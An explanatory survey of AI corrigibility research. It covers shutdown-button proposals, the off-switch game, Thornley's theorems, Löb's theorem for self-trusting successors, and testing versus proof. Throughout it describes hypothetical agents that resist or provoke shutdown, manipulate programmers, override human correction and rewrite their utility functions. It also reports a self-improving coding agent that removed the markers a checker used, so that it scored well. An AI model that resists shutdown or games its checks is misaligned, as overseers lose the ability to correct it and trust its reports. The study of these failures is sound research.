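The agent leaves the machines without a stop command. Making the penalty larger doesn't help, because the compensation grows by the same amount. Soares and colleagues prove that no loss under Uₛ, however large, outweighs even the smallest gain under Uₙ. The agent will therefore not give up any gain under Uₙ to preserve its own shutdown behaviour when it rewrites its code, or to build that behaviour into other systems. By the same reasoning, it would not give up any gain to repair a broken button.

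The compensation also gives the agent an incentive to press its own button after bad news. In the paper's example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then mean the coin landed heads, so E[Uₙ | no press] rises to 10 and the agent builds the arm. The agent also has a reason to remove any mechanism that would press the button after heads. If the programmers tended to shut the agent down after events it scores highly, it would have a reason to change the programmers.

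Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might fix this problem. The agent would base its compensation on what would happen if the button stayed unpressed, whatever the coin did. Half the tosses would still be tails, so the arm would add nothing to the value of 5. They were less hopeful about the machinery example, because there the compensation itself causes the failure. They report that Armstrong's own version avoids that failure but gives the agent an incentive to act as if it had false beliefs and to take bad gambles.

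They also note that Uₛ may be very hard to write. If an agent is ordered to stop halfway through constructing a building, dropping its controls at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building safely could keep the agent running for days.

They concluded that none of the proposals met all five requirements, which left even this simple problem "wide-open". They suspected that no simple combination of the two functions would work, and that a solution might mean giving up utility maximisation. They also saw a conflict within the requirements. An agent that maximises Uₙ until someone presses the button will not devote any resources to keeping its successors correctable, but one told to keep them correctable "at all costs" might go on checking its off switch forever. Russell and colleagues cite the paper for the suggestion that such utility functions may be possible, but they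 do not mention that its own candidates had failed.

### Learning from interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong examined the problem in agents that learn. In one of their examples, a robot can sort boxes indoors or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot may learn that going outside brings less reward and start staying indoors, although the person only wanted to keep it dry.

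Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during learning, it eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it. They prove that Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property under suitable conditions. A Q-learner estimates the value of an action by assuming it will take the best available action next, even if a person then forces it to do something else. A related method called Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so interruptions affect its estimates, but a small change to the method fixes this.

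The proof assumes that the agent keeps exploring and that interruptions leave it enough uninterrupted experience to learn from. It concerns what the agent learns in the long run and does not cover an agent that already understands its off switch and plans around it. Nayebi adds that neither this method nor utility indifference ensures that an agent is honest or that its successors are corrigible.

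### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed a different source of corrigibility in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Their robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences but is unsure what they are, an idea taken from the researchers' work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether it goes ahead. Waiting is useful because the person knows something about those preferences that the robot does not.

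Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Switching off is worth 0.

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch off: 0
- Wait, if the person always decides correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot waits even though nobody compensates it for a possible shutdown. If the person decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot still prefers to wait as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time.

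The result is much weaker when the robot is confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so it will override anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time. This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified. But if the designers gave it the wrong idea of what people want, it will be least willing to accept correction when it is confidently mistaken.

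Soares and colleagues raised this objection two years before the off-switch game. They imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and expect it to respond if they say they are dissatisfied. The agent is unsure how to produce satisfaction, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal, so it would resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives formal examples in which designers' errors in specifying the possible reward functions remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Sven Neth points out that an agent might not value learning about people's preferences, or might not be certain that waiting will teach it those preferences.

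Nayebi cites a result by Andrew Garber and colleagues (2025) for a version of the game in which the robot and the person each see only part of the situation. Giving the person more information, or the robot less, can make the robot less inclined to wait, because the decision to wait conveys information.

### Thornley's theorems

The off-switch game supposes that the robot is trying to satisfy a person's preferences. Thornley asks what happens with a much wider class of agents. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. For instance, the chance of a press might be 30% if the agent does nothing, 5% if it guards the button and 90% if it provokes its operators. He proves three theorems, which in rough form are:

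1. Agents that prefer the button to remain unpressed will try to prevent a press, and agents that prefer a press will try to cause one.
2. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. Agents patient enough to be useful will pay costs now to influence whether someone presses the button later, and the more patient they are, the more they will pay.

Soares and colleagues had shown that expected utility maximisers often have such incentives. Thornley's theorems need weaker conditions, most of which look harmless. For example, the agent's preference between two options must not depend on what else is available. Its preferences must also be transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. And it must care about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself.

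Thornley intends the theorems as a guide for designers. A shutdownable agent has to violate at least one of the conditions, so designers can ask of each one whether they could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether this would help keep the agent shutdownable. At first glance, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

Thorstad thinks the condition about tampering is the weak one. His dog would rather eat something it finds on the pavement than leave it there, but when asked to drop it, the dog comes to prefer dropping it. Similarly, an agent that respects people's wishes could prefer to carry on until somebody asks it to shut down, and then prefer to shut down. Thornley argues that training an aversion to button-tampering by hand would be difficult. Thorstad replies that such training would be necessary only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe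 after an emphatic warning.

That reply somewhat weakens claims about catastrophe, but it makes correction depend on the agent already caring about what people want. An agent with badly mistaken values might not respond to a request, and corrigibility is supposed to cover that case too.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley's own solution is to give the agent incomplete preferences. Economists usually assume that an agent comparing two options either prefers one or is indifferent. Thornley adds a third possibility, a "preferential gap", in which the agent considers neither option at least as good as the other. If one option improves slightly, an indifferent agent will then prefer it, but an agent with a preferential gap may not. For example, someone with a preferential gap between a career in law and one in music may still not prefer law after its salary rises by £10.

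In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, and shutdown ends it. Such an agent prefers delivering six parcels before noon to delivering five, but it has no preference between five parcels before noon and fifty by midnight. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, it will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. It therefore has no reason to give anything up for a longer run or a working off switch. The proposal thus makes agents shutdownable but doesn't lead them to make the repairs that Soares and colleagues wanted.

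Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in the coin-collecting games described earlier. They trained agents with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length of game, and measured the agents' "neutrality" and "usefulness". Neutrality is highest when an agent is equally likely to choose each available length. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. According to Thorstad, the agents came close to the maximum on both.

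Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness misses a loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and two in a long one. An agent that always chooses the long game collects two coins. A neutral agent plays each game half the time and collects 1.5 on average, yet both get a perfect score for usefulness because each collects every coin available in the time it has. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5, and the loss can grow without limit. Thorstad calls this a "safety tax" and compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because they will have more money that way whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

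Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Whether the drawback matters depends on how often an agent needs to keep itself running longer to do its job well. A delivery robot rarely needs to, but an agent managing a long research project might often need to.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game. It adds a shutdown variable to every act, and the robot can change this variable by blocking or causing its own shutdown. One of its requirements is that preferences about tasks and preferences about shutdown should not depend on each other.

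### Rewarding deference directly

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) revives the idea of compensation in a different form. In its experiments, the agent moves around a grid and ordinarily earns 32 for reaching a goal, with later rewards discounted. The transformed agent predicts how much it would earn if it rejected a shutdown signal. It receives that amount whether it rejects or accepts the signal, plus a bonus of 8 for accepting. If it expects to earn 20 after rejecting the signal, it receives 28 for accepting.

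A bonus like this would normally give the agent a reason to seek shutdown. To avoid that, the transformed agent has a discount factor of 0, so it considers only the immediate reward and has no incentive to arrange a bonus for later. It can still plan, because its predictions of what it would earn by carrying on include later rewards.

The agents accepted shutdown in 89% of runs when both of the grid's shutdown tiles worked, and in 92% when only the designated tile worked. When the designated tile was out of order, they went to the goal. That is the right behaviour if the operators left the signal off deliberately, but not if the switch failed by accident. A grid world also cannot show whether the method would work for an agent that predicts its own future reward poorly.

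Nayebi claims to have the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. He first proves that no single reward function of the ordinary kind can satisfy all five requirements in every environment where an agent can shut itself down, tamper with its rewards or reach catastrophes that its reward function scores positively. He then replaces the single reward with five separate utilities. In order of priority, they reward the agent for:

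1. waiting for human approval
2. keeping the off switch accessible
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task

The agent adds the five and weights them so that a gain at a lower level cannot make up for a loss at a higher one. Suppose the task utility ranges from −10 to 10 and the weights, from the top, are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. An agent that acts without approval gets −73 for deference instead of 73, a loss of 146. The most it could gain from lying, irreversible effects and the task together is 2 × 42 + 41 + 2 × 10 = 145, so it waits for approval.

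This guarantee is exact only if the agent has the right utilities and plans perfectly. Nayebi also bounds the probability of failure when the agent has learned the utilities imperfectly. With the weights above, and also assuming that any irreversible effect lowers the fourth utility by at least 0.5, an error of 0.05 in the total utility allows a failure probability of up to 61%, even with perfect planning. Designers could choose weights with wider margins, but they would then have to keep the error in the larger weighted total equally small.

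Nayebi extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and create other agents, which must inherit the same five utilities. This theorem is very restrictive because each safety margin must exceed a quantity that grows with the discount factor, and with his ordering of the weights this is possible only if the factor is below 0.1. As the previous section explained, an agent that discounts the future so steeply has little reason to resist shutdown anyway and is bad at long tasks.

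The claim that people benefit from the agent also assumes "vigilance", meaning that the overseer switches the agent off whenever the agent's action would be worse than shutdown, given what the overseer knows. Nayebi says the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models. Developers would still have to find a way to train a model to have these five utilities.

### What developers ask of their models

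The companies that train language models mostly describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language and train their models towards it, rather than using any of these constructions. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, tells models not to pursue goals of their own such as self-preservation, evading shutdown or accumulating computing power and credentials.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Its reason, close to that of Soares and colleagues, is that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it. The constitution allows Claude to disagree openly and to refuse work it considers wrong, but not to lie, sabotage its work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown and retraining. Anthropic distinguishes this from blind obedience, even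 to Anthropic itself.

These documents state what the companies want, but training may not achieve it. The shutdown experiments in the previous section show how much a model's behaviour can depend on the wording of its instructions.

Another objection to full corrigibility, which applies even if training could achieve it, is that a system that accepts every correction is a tool of whoever controls it. Soares and colleagues write about cooperation with "the programmers" as if it were clear who they were and that their corrections would be improvements. Thornley assumes for simplicity that all humans want the same things, while acknowledging that this is false. If a thief steals a fully corrigible system, or a government takes it over to persecute people, the system will accept corrections from its new operators as readily as it did from the old ones.

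Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes refusing from resisting. Under the constitution, Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Even then, it should not deceive the thief or resist retraining. This offers limited protection, because a thief with enough skill could train the refusals away. A model that fought back would protect better against thieves, but it would have to judge for itself who its legitimate operators were, and a mistake could lead it to resist legitimate correction.

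## Self-modifying systems and the limits of proof

One condition for corrigibility is that a system stays correctable as it modifies itself or builds other systems. Checking the original program alone cannot establish this, because a later version may run different code. Russell and colleagues raise the general problem under verification, asking what anyone could prove about systems that "modify, extend, or improve themselves, possibly many times in succession".

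Ordinary learning doesn't raise this problem in full. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that a Q-learning agent changes its behaviour with experience but still follows one fixed rule for turning past experience into actions. Engineers can study that rule, but a system that rewrites itself can replace it, including the part that decides which rewrites to accept.

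Suppose the makers of a delivery robot want every future version of it to be safe, in some sense that they have defined. They could try to prove two things:

1. The first version is safe.
2. A safe version only ever replaces itself with another safe version.

Together, the two proofs would cover every later version. People might manage the first in the usual way. The second has to hold for designs that nobody has seen yet, so the robot itself must be able to check a proposed successor.

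### Trusting a successor without predicting it

A system usually has reason to replace itself only if its successor will find better actions than it could, so it can't list and check those actions in advance. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent could still reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. Their term refers to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who argued that people could not foresee what greater minds would do. MIRI announced the paper in *New report* (2015), a blog post of 15 January. Russell and colleagues cite the paper as a 2014 report.

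Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia about AI alignment, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good grounds for believing that it would try to win and would search effectively. Similarly, the formal theory restricts an agent to general statements about its successor's actions. The robot tries to prove that every action its successor takes is safe, without first working out that the successor will turn left at the bridge.

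A single agent reasons the same way about its own future thinking. A chess player who decides to think for another minute can't know what those thoughts will be, but expects them to be aimed at winning. *Vingean reflection* calls an agent "reflectively stable" if it already thinks the way it wants to think.

### Löb's theorem and the obstacle to self-trust

The simplest model is an agent that acts only on proof. It has a formal system T, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, and it takes an action only after deriving in T that the action is safe. Suppose the delivery robot works like this and is considering a successor that follows the same rule, with the same T, but finds proofs faster. Write Prov(A) for "there is a proof of A in T". The robot would like to argue as follows:

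1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. (The robot can confirm this from the successor's code.)
2. So if the successor takes action b, then Prov(b is safe).
3. Whatever T proves is true.
4. So if the successor takes action b, b is safe.

Step 3 claims that T is sound, meaning that Prov(A) → A for every statement A. The robot accepts only what it can derive in T, so it would have to prove in T that T is sound. Two theorems of mathematical logic rule this out. They apply to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic and has axioms a computer could list. One such system is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These systems can express claims about their own proofs because logicians can code sentences and proofs as numbers.

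Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a system of this kind can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Consistency, Con(T), means that T doesn't prove a falsehood such as 0 = 1. In symbols, where ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ "does not prove":

If T is consistent, then T ⊬ Con(T).

Löb's theorem extends this from 0 = 1 to any statement:

If T ⊢ Prov(A) → A, then T ⊢ A.

In words, T can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only when it can prove A anyway. This follows quickly from Gödel's theorem. Suppose T proves Prov(A) → A, and we add "A is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove A. But if T does not prove A, adding "A is false" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must therefore be inconsistent. Since adding "A is false" to T causes a contradiction, T proves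 A.

Suppose the designers add to T the claim that T, including this addition, is sound. T then proves that if "driving into the canal is safe" is provable in T, it is true. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that driving into the canal is safe. The same argument applies to every other statement, including 0 = 1, so a proof in T is no longer evidence that a statement is true.

The robot therefore can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. It could check each of the successor's proofs, but it would then lose much of the benefit of having a successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. An agent design "tiles" if agents of that design will approve successors of the same design, as a floor pattern repeats from one tile to the next.

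The copy is exactly as safe as the original, so the obstacle doesn't reveal a fault in the successor. A system's proof of its own soundness wouldn't provide much assurance either, because, as *Montague's Paradox without Necessitation* (2016) notes, anyone who starts from inconsistent premises can prove any system sound. But the robot already acts on whatever it derives in T, so it is odd that it can't trust another machine that does the same.

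Russell and colleagues say that a strong enough formal system can't verify similar systems "in the obvious way". They leave open whether anyone can overcome this problem and whether other verification methods of similar strength would have the same kind of problem.

### Changing what the agent may act on

The other source they cite is *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver 2013), which the mathematician Nik Weaver wrote after a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Weaver considers a machine that may take some action once it has verified a statement A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can't act on the report until it has checked the proof line by line, even though it knows in advance how the check will turn out. The same problem can arise without an assistant,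 for instance if the machine has a short proof that a proof of A exists but the proof of A itself is astronomically long.

The designers could fix both cases by changing the rule for action, so that a proof of Prov(A) permits whatever a proof of A permits. This leaves T as it was, so Löb's theorem causes no trouble. But Weaver gives two cases that the new rule doesn't cover:

- The machine needs "A(n) holds for every n", for example that a robot stays off the railway line at every step n. It has proved that each A(n) is provable, but from this it can derive neither the general statement nor that the general statement is provable.
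- The machine has proved "either A is true or A is provable", without proving which. Either half would permit the action, but it has neither half separately.

Weaver's own solution adds the notion of an "assertible" statement, one that has a perfect rational justification. His axioms allow the step from A to "A is assertible" but have no general rule for going from "A is assertible" to A. He also drops the assumption that every statement involving assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, he builds a system that proves that all its own theorems are assertible.

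If the designers let the machine act whenever it proves "A is assertible", it can act in both cases. In the first, a later axiom lets it infer "the general statement is assertible" from "each A(n) is assertible". In the second, A is assertible either way: if it is true, by the first axiom, and if it is provable, because all theorems are assertible.

Löb's theorem does not apply, since the system never proves that provable statements are true, only that they are assertible. Weaver shows that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement to be assertible. This gives designers a good reason to adopt the rule for action, but they, rather than the machine, have to accept that the arithmetic is sound.

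### Ever weaker successors and the procrastination paradox

Another option is to give the successor a weaker formal system. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the claim that T₀ is sound, let T₂ be T₁ plus the claim that T₁ is sound, and so on. A robot using T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, because T₁₀₀ includes the claim that T₉₉ is sound. That successor can approve one that uses T₉₈. After a hundred replacements, the robot uses T₀ and can't approve another successor.

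Starting with a higher number only postpones this. Each generation also reasons in a weaker system than the one before, even though the rewrites were meant to be improvements.

Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about endless sequences of systems in which each system proves the next one sound. If all the systems extend Peano arithmetic, they can have only nonstandard models, number systems with extra, infinitely large elements besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each system therefore proves something false about the ordinary numbers, even if it never contradicts itself.

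Suppose a robot has to press a button, but it does not matter on which day. Each day it can either press the button or build a successor for the next day and leave the job to it. Each version can prove that its successor will ensure that the button gets pressed, so no version ever presses it. The claim that someone will press the button on some day n could be true only if there were infinitely late days.

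An agent that trusts its successors' proofs too freely may put off its task for ever, and one that trusts them too little can't replace itself. Both problems arise for agents that require proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent might be 99% confident that what its successor proves is true, and judge that good enough. Armstrong did not show that agents of this kind would approve successors like themselves. Twelve years after the obstacle was named, *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

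### Would an improving system keep its goals?

An agent that can assess a successor correctly might still choose one with different goals. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* asks whether an AI with desirable goals would retain them as it improves itself. Its analogy is a brain implant that raises a person's IQ but makes them want to kill their loved ones. Few people would accept the implant, because they would judge it by their current values. Omohundro and Bostrom use the same reasoning to predict that agents will protect their goals.

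The survey does not assume this. It suggests studying whether people keep their values as their abilities grow through childhood and adolescence. It also mentions that almost nobody values the will of Zeus any more, presumably because people learned that he doesn't exist, but says it is unclear how much such cases reveal about AI. Another question is whether, if an agent balances several goals or ethical systems, its successors would respect the same ones.

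Everitt and colleagues show that the answer depends on how designers define the value the agent maximises. Their example is a chess-playing agent that enters its moves through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Because of a bug, it can also enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives 1.

Suppose the agent has a discount factor of 0.9, so a steady reward of r per step is worth r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r. If it keeps its goal, it earns 0.5 per step, worth 5. If it enters the command, it stops trying to win and earns only 0.1 per step from chess, worth 1 by the original scoring. By the new scoring, it gets 1 per step, worth 10. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which assess the command differently:

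| Agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Enter the command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 | Enters the command |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming that it will go on acting as now | 5 | 5 | May do either |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, taking into account how the change will affect its actions | 5 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

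They prove the general version of each result. A hedonistic agent does best by giving itself the highest possible score in every situation. In the worst case, it works only to keep itself running and might be hard to stop. They warn that designs based on reinforcement learning can create this incentive. An ignorant agent has no such aim, but it may damage itself because it does not foresee that changing its program will change what it does.

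A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but in the situations that actually arise, every later version performs as well by the original utility function as the first would have. The designers don't need to penalise self-modification to get this result. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier result for agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain, and compares it with Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues' result is broader than Hibbard's because it covers all optimal policies, including those that make changes for no gain.

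Their theorem makes the large assumption that the agent knows what every modification would do to its future behaviour. An agent facing the Löbian obstacle can't establish this about a successor. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the program that reports the score, since this would change the agent's input but not its utility function.

The value of preserving a goal also depends on whether the goal is a good one. A realistic agent resists its designers' attempts to correct a badly written utility function. If they intended the function to change as the agent learned about human values, it will have an incentive to stop learning. It may also remove any exploration that lowers its expected utility, although it needs to explore to find errors in its model of the world. Solving goal stability first would therefore make corrigibility harder to achieve.

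### Testing in place of proof

One objection is that engineers seldom prove anything about a learning system. They run it, measure how often it fails, and fix or discard versions that do badly. People also plan around their own future decisions without proving that their reasoning is sound, so it is odd to require this of a machine. The FLI survey accepts that software engineering methods and standards may be the best way to gain confidence in large AI systems. It adds that even if proof were better in the long run, it could be too expensive for the teams closest to building very capable systems.

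The self-improving programs that researchers have built rely on tests. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues use tests because most changes to a program cannot in practice be proved beneficial. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a large language model to write and edit software. The system picks an agent, has the agent change its own code, and tries the new version on programming problems. It adds new versions that still work to the archive.

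The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents improved the tools and procedures around the language model but did not change the model itself.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version scored well by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect such claims. The researchers caught this because they could read the code. This is the same kind of failure as the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again, with the added problem that each version's score decides which versions survive.

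Statistics also give weaker assurance than they seem to. Suppose a delivery robot completes 3,000 test runs without an accident. If its true accident rate were one in 1,000, it would have about a 5% chance of doing this, so its makers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But a fleet that makes a million deliveries could still have hundreds of accidents. The calculation also assumes that real deliveries resemble the tests. The survey lists bugs that break this assumption, such as a number that grows too large for its storage only after a long run, or a fault that disappears when somebody uses debugging tools to find it.

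Small risks add up when a system rewrites itself repeatedly. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving safety, regardless of how earlier rewrites turned out, the chance that all of them preserve it is about 90% after 100 rewrites and about 37% after 1,000. This is the best argument for wanting something like proof. The argument is weaker where people can test each version and return to an old one, because they then lose only some time to a bad rewrite. It is much stronger where a bad version can interfere with the tests or prevent its own removal.

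In systems like Zhang and colleagues' archive, people still fix the tests and the procedure for choosing among versions. In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) consider this a limitation, arguing that current self-improvement procedures are rigid, don't carry over well between kinds of task, and scale poorly as agents become more capable. They want agents with an intrinsic ability to evaluate and adapt their own learning processes. That might produce better agents, but it would also remove the one part of the system that people could check once and then rely on.

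Developers already use models to help make later models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, and it relied on its own models for the ratings behind this figure. The figure doesn't mean that Claude chooses its own successor, but anyone checking later versions will have to examine a growing amount of work that other models directed.

### From formal statements to physical events

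A proof about a program's variables doesn't guarantee what happens in the physical world, which is what people care about. Suppose engineers prove that a delivery robot's software sends the "brake" signal whenever the distance sensor reads less than two metres. The robot can still hit someone if the sensor has mud on it, the brakes are worn or the pavement is icy. To rule that out, the engineers would need to describe the sensor, brakes and pavement in the same formal terms as the software, and have some reason to believe the description is accurate.

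Russell and colleagues hope for a general theory that "links functional specification to physical states of affairs", though they don't offer one. They want to apply it to systems that nobody designed with verification in mind, and to designs outside the usual picture of an agent, such as powerful prediction systems, theorem-provers and agents that settle for a good enough result. Such a theory might also let us show rigorously that a system can't take certain kinds of action, or even carry out certain kinds of reasoning.

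Russell and Tegmark returned to the idea in 2024 as two of the many co-authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues. The proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that people find acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

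For the delivery robot, the world model would cover worn brakes and ice, the specification might set a limit on the probability of a collision, and the verifier would have to prove that the robot stays under this limit. Because the guarantee can be probabilistic, the world model doesn't have to predict every event. An untrusted AI could help find the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A separate verifier would also lessen the difficulty with self-modification, since it could examine each new version of the robot's software and no version would need to verify its successor. People would still have to trust the verifier and keep later versions of the software from changing it.

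Critics doubt that anyone can supply the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and that models of the physical world are too incomplete for strong guarantees against the most serious threats. Guaranteeing a limit on a robot's speed requires only some mechanics, but guaranteeing that an AI will never help create a dangerous disease would require a model of how a vast number of possible molecules affect the human body and of what people might do with the AI's advice.

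This criticism is convincing for AI systems that give advice or act freely in many fields. It matters less for narrow uses, such as controlling a machine whose physics engineers already understand. In the 2015 article's terms, the proposal still yields only a proof that behaviour satisfies ψ if the environment satisfies φ. Its supporters put much more effort into writing down φ, but they still have to check by observation whether φ is true.

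### The intelligence explosion

How much all this matters depends partly on how fast systems could improve themselves. Russell and colleagues cite the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". They define the term only as "rapid, sustained self-improvement" and give no date or probability.

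Russell and colleagues also don't adopt Good's conclusion. They quote a mostly sceptical AAAI panel, some of whose members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a way to distinguish different kinds of accelerating intelligence. Russell and colleagues suggest theoretical work and forecasting, and they invite researchers to "extend or critique" the approaches begun by MIRI and others.

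This caution is reasonable, because self-improvement alone doesn't imply an explosion. Suppose a system's first rewrite raises its score on some measure of ability by 10 points. If each later rewrite adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points. If each adds 1.2 times as much, the first ten rewrites add about 260 points in total. The rate of improvement also depends on how long each rewrite takes, and on experiments and hardware that a more capable program may not be able to speed up.

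The figures from practice don't show which case is closer to the truth. Zhang and colleagues' agents more than doubled their scores, but the underlying model did not improve, and a score capped at 100% can't show unlimited growth. Anthropic's 26% measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster the work goes. If that share took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If the share were 90%, research would go ten times as fast, and people would have a tenth of the time to test each new version before the next one arrived.

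## Reasoning about oneself, other agents and unproved mathematics

A robot that acts only on proof is an idealisation, because real agents have to act before they have finished thinking, alongside other agents, and with only a rough idea of what follows from what they already know. The 2015 article covers these difficulties in its most theoretical paragraph, which is under validity. Russell and colleagues write that logic, probability and decision theory still leave open problems about how to reason and decide. They think solving these problems "may make the behavior of very capable systems much more reliable and predictable". They name four problems and suspect that all of them are closely linked.

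### Deciding when thinking takes time

Expected-utility calculations usually ignore the time an agent spends thinking, even though a late decision may be worth less. For example, a delivery robot that knows a 30-minute route can stand still to search for a better one, but the time it spends searching adds to the delivery time.

| Minutes of search | Minutes on the road | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
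| 1 | 25 | 26 |
| 2 | 23 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 25.5 |

The robot does best to search for two minutes. But to find this out, it has to estimate before each minute how much time another minute of searching would save, and the estimates themselves take time. It makes three before it stops, so if each takes 30 seconds, the delivery takes 26.5 minutes in all. The robot could first consider whether the estimates are worth making, but that would also take time.

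Russell and colleagues cite two older papers on the problem, by Eric Horvitz (1987) and by Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995). Russell and Subramanian stop the regress by comparing whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. In the example, a program that always searches for two minutes beats one that pauses to make estimates, even though it never calculates when to stop. The designers still have to find the best program, but they can do that in advance.

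### Programs that read each other's code

Two agents that think alike tend to choose alike, and decision theorists disagree about what follows from this. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so the usual advice is to defect, but two players who follow it get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating.

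The advice to defect is less convincing when the players are two robots with the same program and the same experiences. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, ask whether such a robot should act as if its decision controlled both robots. If so, it should cooperate, because it is choosing between 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 paper on "program equilibrium", which Russell and colleagues cite, makes the link between the players explicit. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium.

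This cooperation is fragile, because changing one character of the code ends it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call the program CliqueBot for this reason. Simulating the other program doesn't work either, because if both programs try it, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

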